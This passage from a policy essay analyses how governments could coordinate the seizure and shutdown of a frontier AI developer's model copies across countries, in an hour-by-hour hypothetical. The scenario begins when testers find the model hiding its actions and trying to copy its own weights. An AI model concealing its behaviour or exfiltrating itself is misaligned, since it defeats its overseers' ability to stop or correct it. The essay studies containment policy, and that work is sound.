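- continue the service for 90 days after a takeover, as long as someone pays;
- accept instructions from the new managers once they have shown a specified proof of authority;
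- stop a named model and seal its storage when the managers or the host authority ask.

These clauses could not override an order from the host state, and suppliers might charge more for accepting them. Global banks include similar clauses because regulators require it. If Congress passed the MONITOR Act, the regulator might be able to require such contracts before approving a model, but the developer would still have to persuade foreign suppliers to sign.

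### The first 72 hours

Suppose American testers discover that the example developer's main model has been hiding its actions and trying to copy its own weights. At noon Washington time on a Friday, the US government buys the parent's shares under a law that compensates the owners. The government wants to stop every copy of the model and later restart a repaired version.

The parent controls most of the decryption keys from California. But the London researchers have an unencrypted copy, and the cloud companies in the UAE and Japan have their own keys. It is 5 p.m. in London, 9 p.m. in Abu Dhabi and 2 a.m. on Saturday in Tokyo.

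#### Without a group

**Hours 0 to 12.** The new managers withdraw the keys and send all the servers a stop command. The American, Irish, Norwegian and Emirati servers shut down. A London engineer, unsure who is now in charge, disconnects the research copy and locks it away. The London directors ask their lawyers whether the new managers have any authority. A Norwegian hospital loses the model it uses to sort patient referrals, and the cloud company in Norway gives notice that it will cancel its contract because control of the customer has changed. American diplomats spend the evening finding out which agencies to call.

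**Hours 12 to 24.** British ministers cannot tell whether the United States is trying to contain a dangerous model or acquire it as a weapon. They order the London company not to export or delete its copy. In Abu Dhabi, the cloud company uses its own key to restart the model for government ministries.

**Hours 24 to 48.** The United States offers Britain its test results, but the two must first agree on who may see them. It also threatens to stop chip sales to the UAE, whose officials reply that nobody has shown them evidence of a danger. Several London researchers resign.

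Between hours 48 and 72, Britain receives the test results and begins to study them. At noon on Monday, the model is still running in the UAE and a usable copy is in London. Nobody has contacted the Japanese cloud company, because the new managers have not discovered the backup.

#### With a group

In the hour before the takeover, the United States warns one named official in each of the five host states and sends the evidence to the British and Japanese institutes. It decides not to tell the developer's foreign staff, because one of them might copy the model.

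**Hours 0 to 12.** The hosts impose their temporary holds at noon Washington time. The new managers withdraw the keys, and the cloud companies in the UAE and Japan seal their copies as their contracts require. British officials find the research copy on the register and seal the drive in London. Norway recognizes the takeover that night and lets the cloud company run an older model for the hospital. The older model makes more mistakes, so the hospital checks its output by hand.

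**Hours 12 to 48.** Ireland recognizes the takeover after consulting the AI Office. Britain does so on condition that the sealed drive stays in London, and the United States accepts. The Japanese institute reproduces the model's hidden behavior, but the British institute's results are inconclusive. Japan agrees to delete its backup. The UAE says the evidence is too weak and asks for a guarantee that it will get the repaired model.

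**Hours 48 to 72.** In the earlier bargaining example, the UAE doubted the promise of American access, and the offer would have been $1 billion short even if the UAE had fully trusted it. A divided key to the repaired model now makes the promise credible, and the United States has prepared an offer of chip licenses worth the missing $1 billion. This is just enough for the UAE to agree to recognize the takeover on Monday morning.

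If the UAE had refused, its hold would have expired at noon, and the United States would have had one country left to persuade instead of three. The group would also not have helped against a copy stolen before Friday, or one that Emirati officials secretly made before sealing the original.

### Objections

Every government that receives a warning could leak it, and a leak gives someone time to hide a copy. Whether the warning is worth the risk depends on how much it improves cooperation. The earlier five-state example, with its 0.59 probability of success, can serve as the case without a warning. Suppose preparation and a warning raise each state's probability of complying from 0.9 to 0.97, but each state has a 0.05 chance of a leak that ruins the attempt. The probability of success is then (0.97 × 0.95)⁵, or about 0.66. If each state's chance of a leak is 0.1, the probability of success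 falls to 0.51, which is lower than without a warning. The break-even point is a leak probability of about 0.07 per state.

The figures are invented, but they support preparing long in advance and giving short warning. Officials can draft orders years before they might be needed and keep them secret. A nervous founder could still infer from the group's existence that governments had a plan, and might respond by moving a copy of the model to a country outside the group.

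A powerful home state may also see little need for anyone's consent. The United States made Anthropic's newest models unavailable worldwide in June 2026 without asking its allies, and American officials may conclude that they can do so again. They are probably right about services that run on American companies' servers, but they would need more help with an offline copy in London, a backup encrypted with a foreign company's key, or a site they wanted to keep running for months. A US government that expected none of these problems would have little reason to join a crisis management group, and nothing in the bills before Congress suggests that their sponsors are considering such problems.

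China is unlikely to join a group for an American developer, and the United States is unlikely to join one for a Chinese developer. This matters less than it would for a global treaty, because each group needs only the countries where its developer has a material presence. China would not be in the example developer's group anyway. But a group would have no power over a rival state that stole the developer's weights, or over anyone who had downloaded weights the developer had published.

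Host states may fear that a takeover announced as a safety measure is really a seizure for military advantage. Promised limits on use would not remove this fear, since nobody outside the American government could fully verify them. A host state could protect itself by agreeing only to stop or seal local copies and refusing ever to send them to the United States. The American military could still use the copy in California, but it could do that without a crisis management group, and the host would not have helped it. The United States would lose some foreign research and computing power under such an agreement, but Britain and Norway would probably be more willing to sign it than one that required them to hand everything over.
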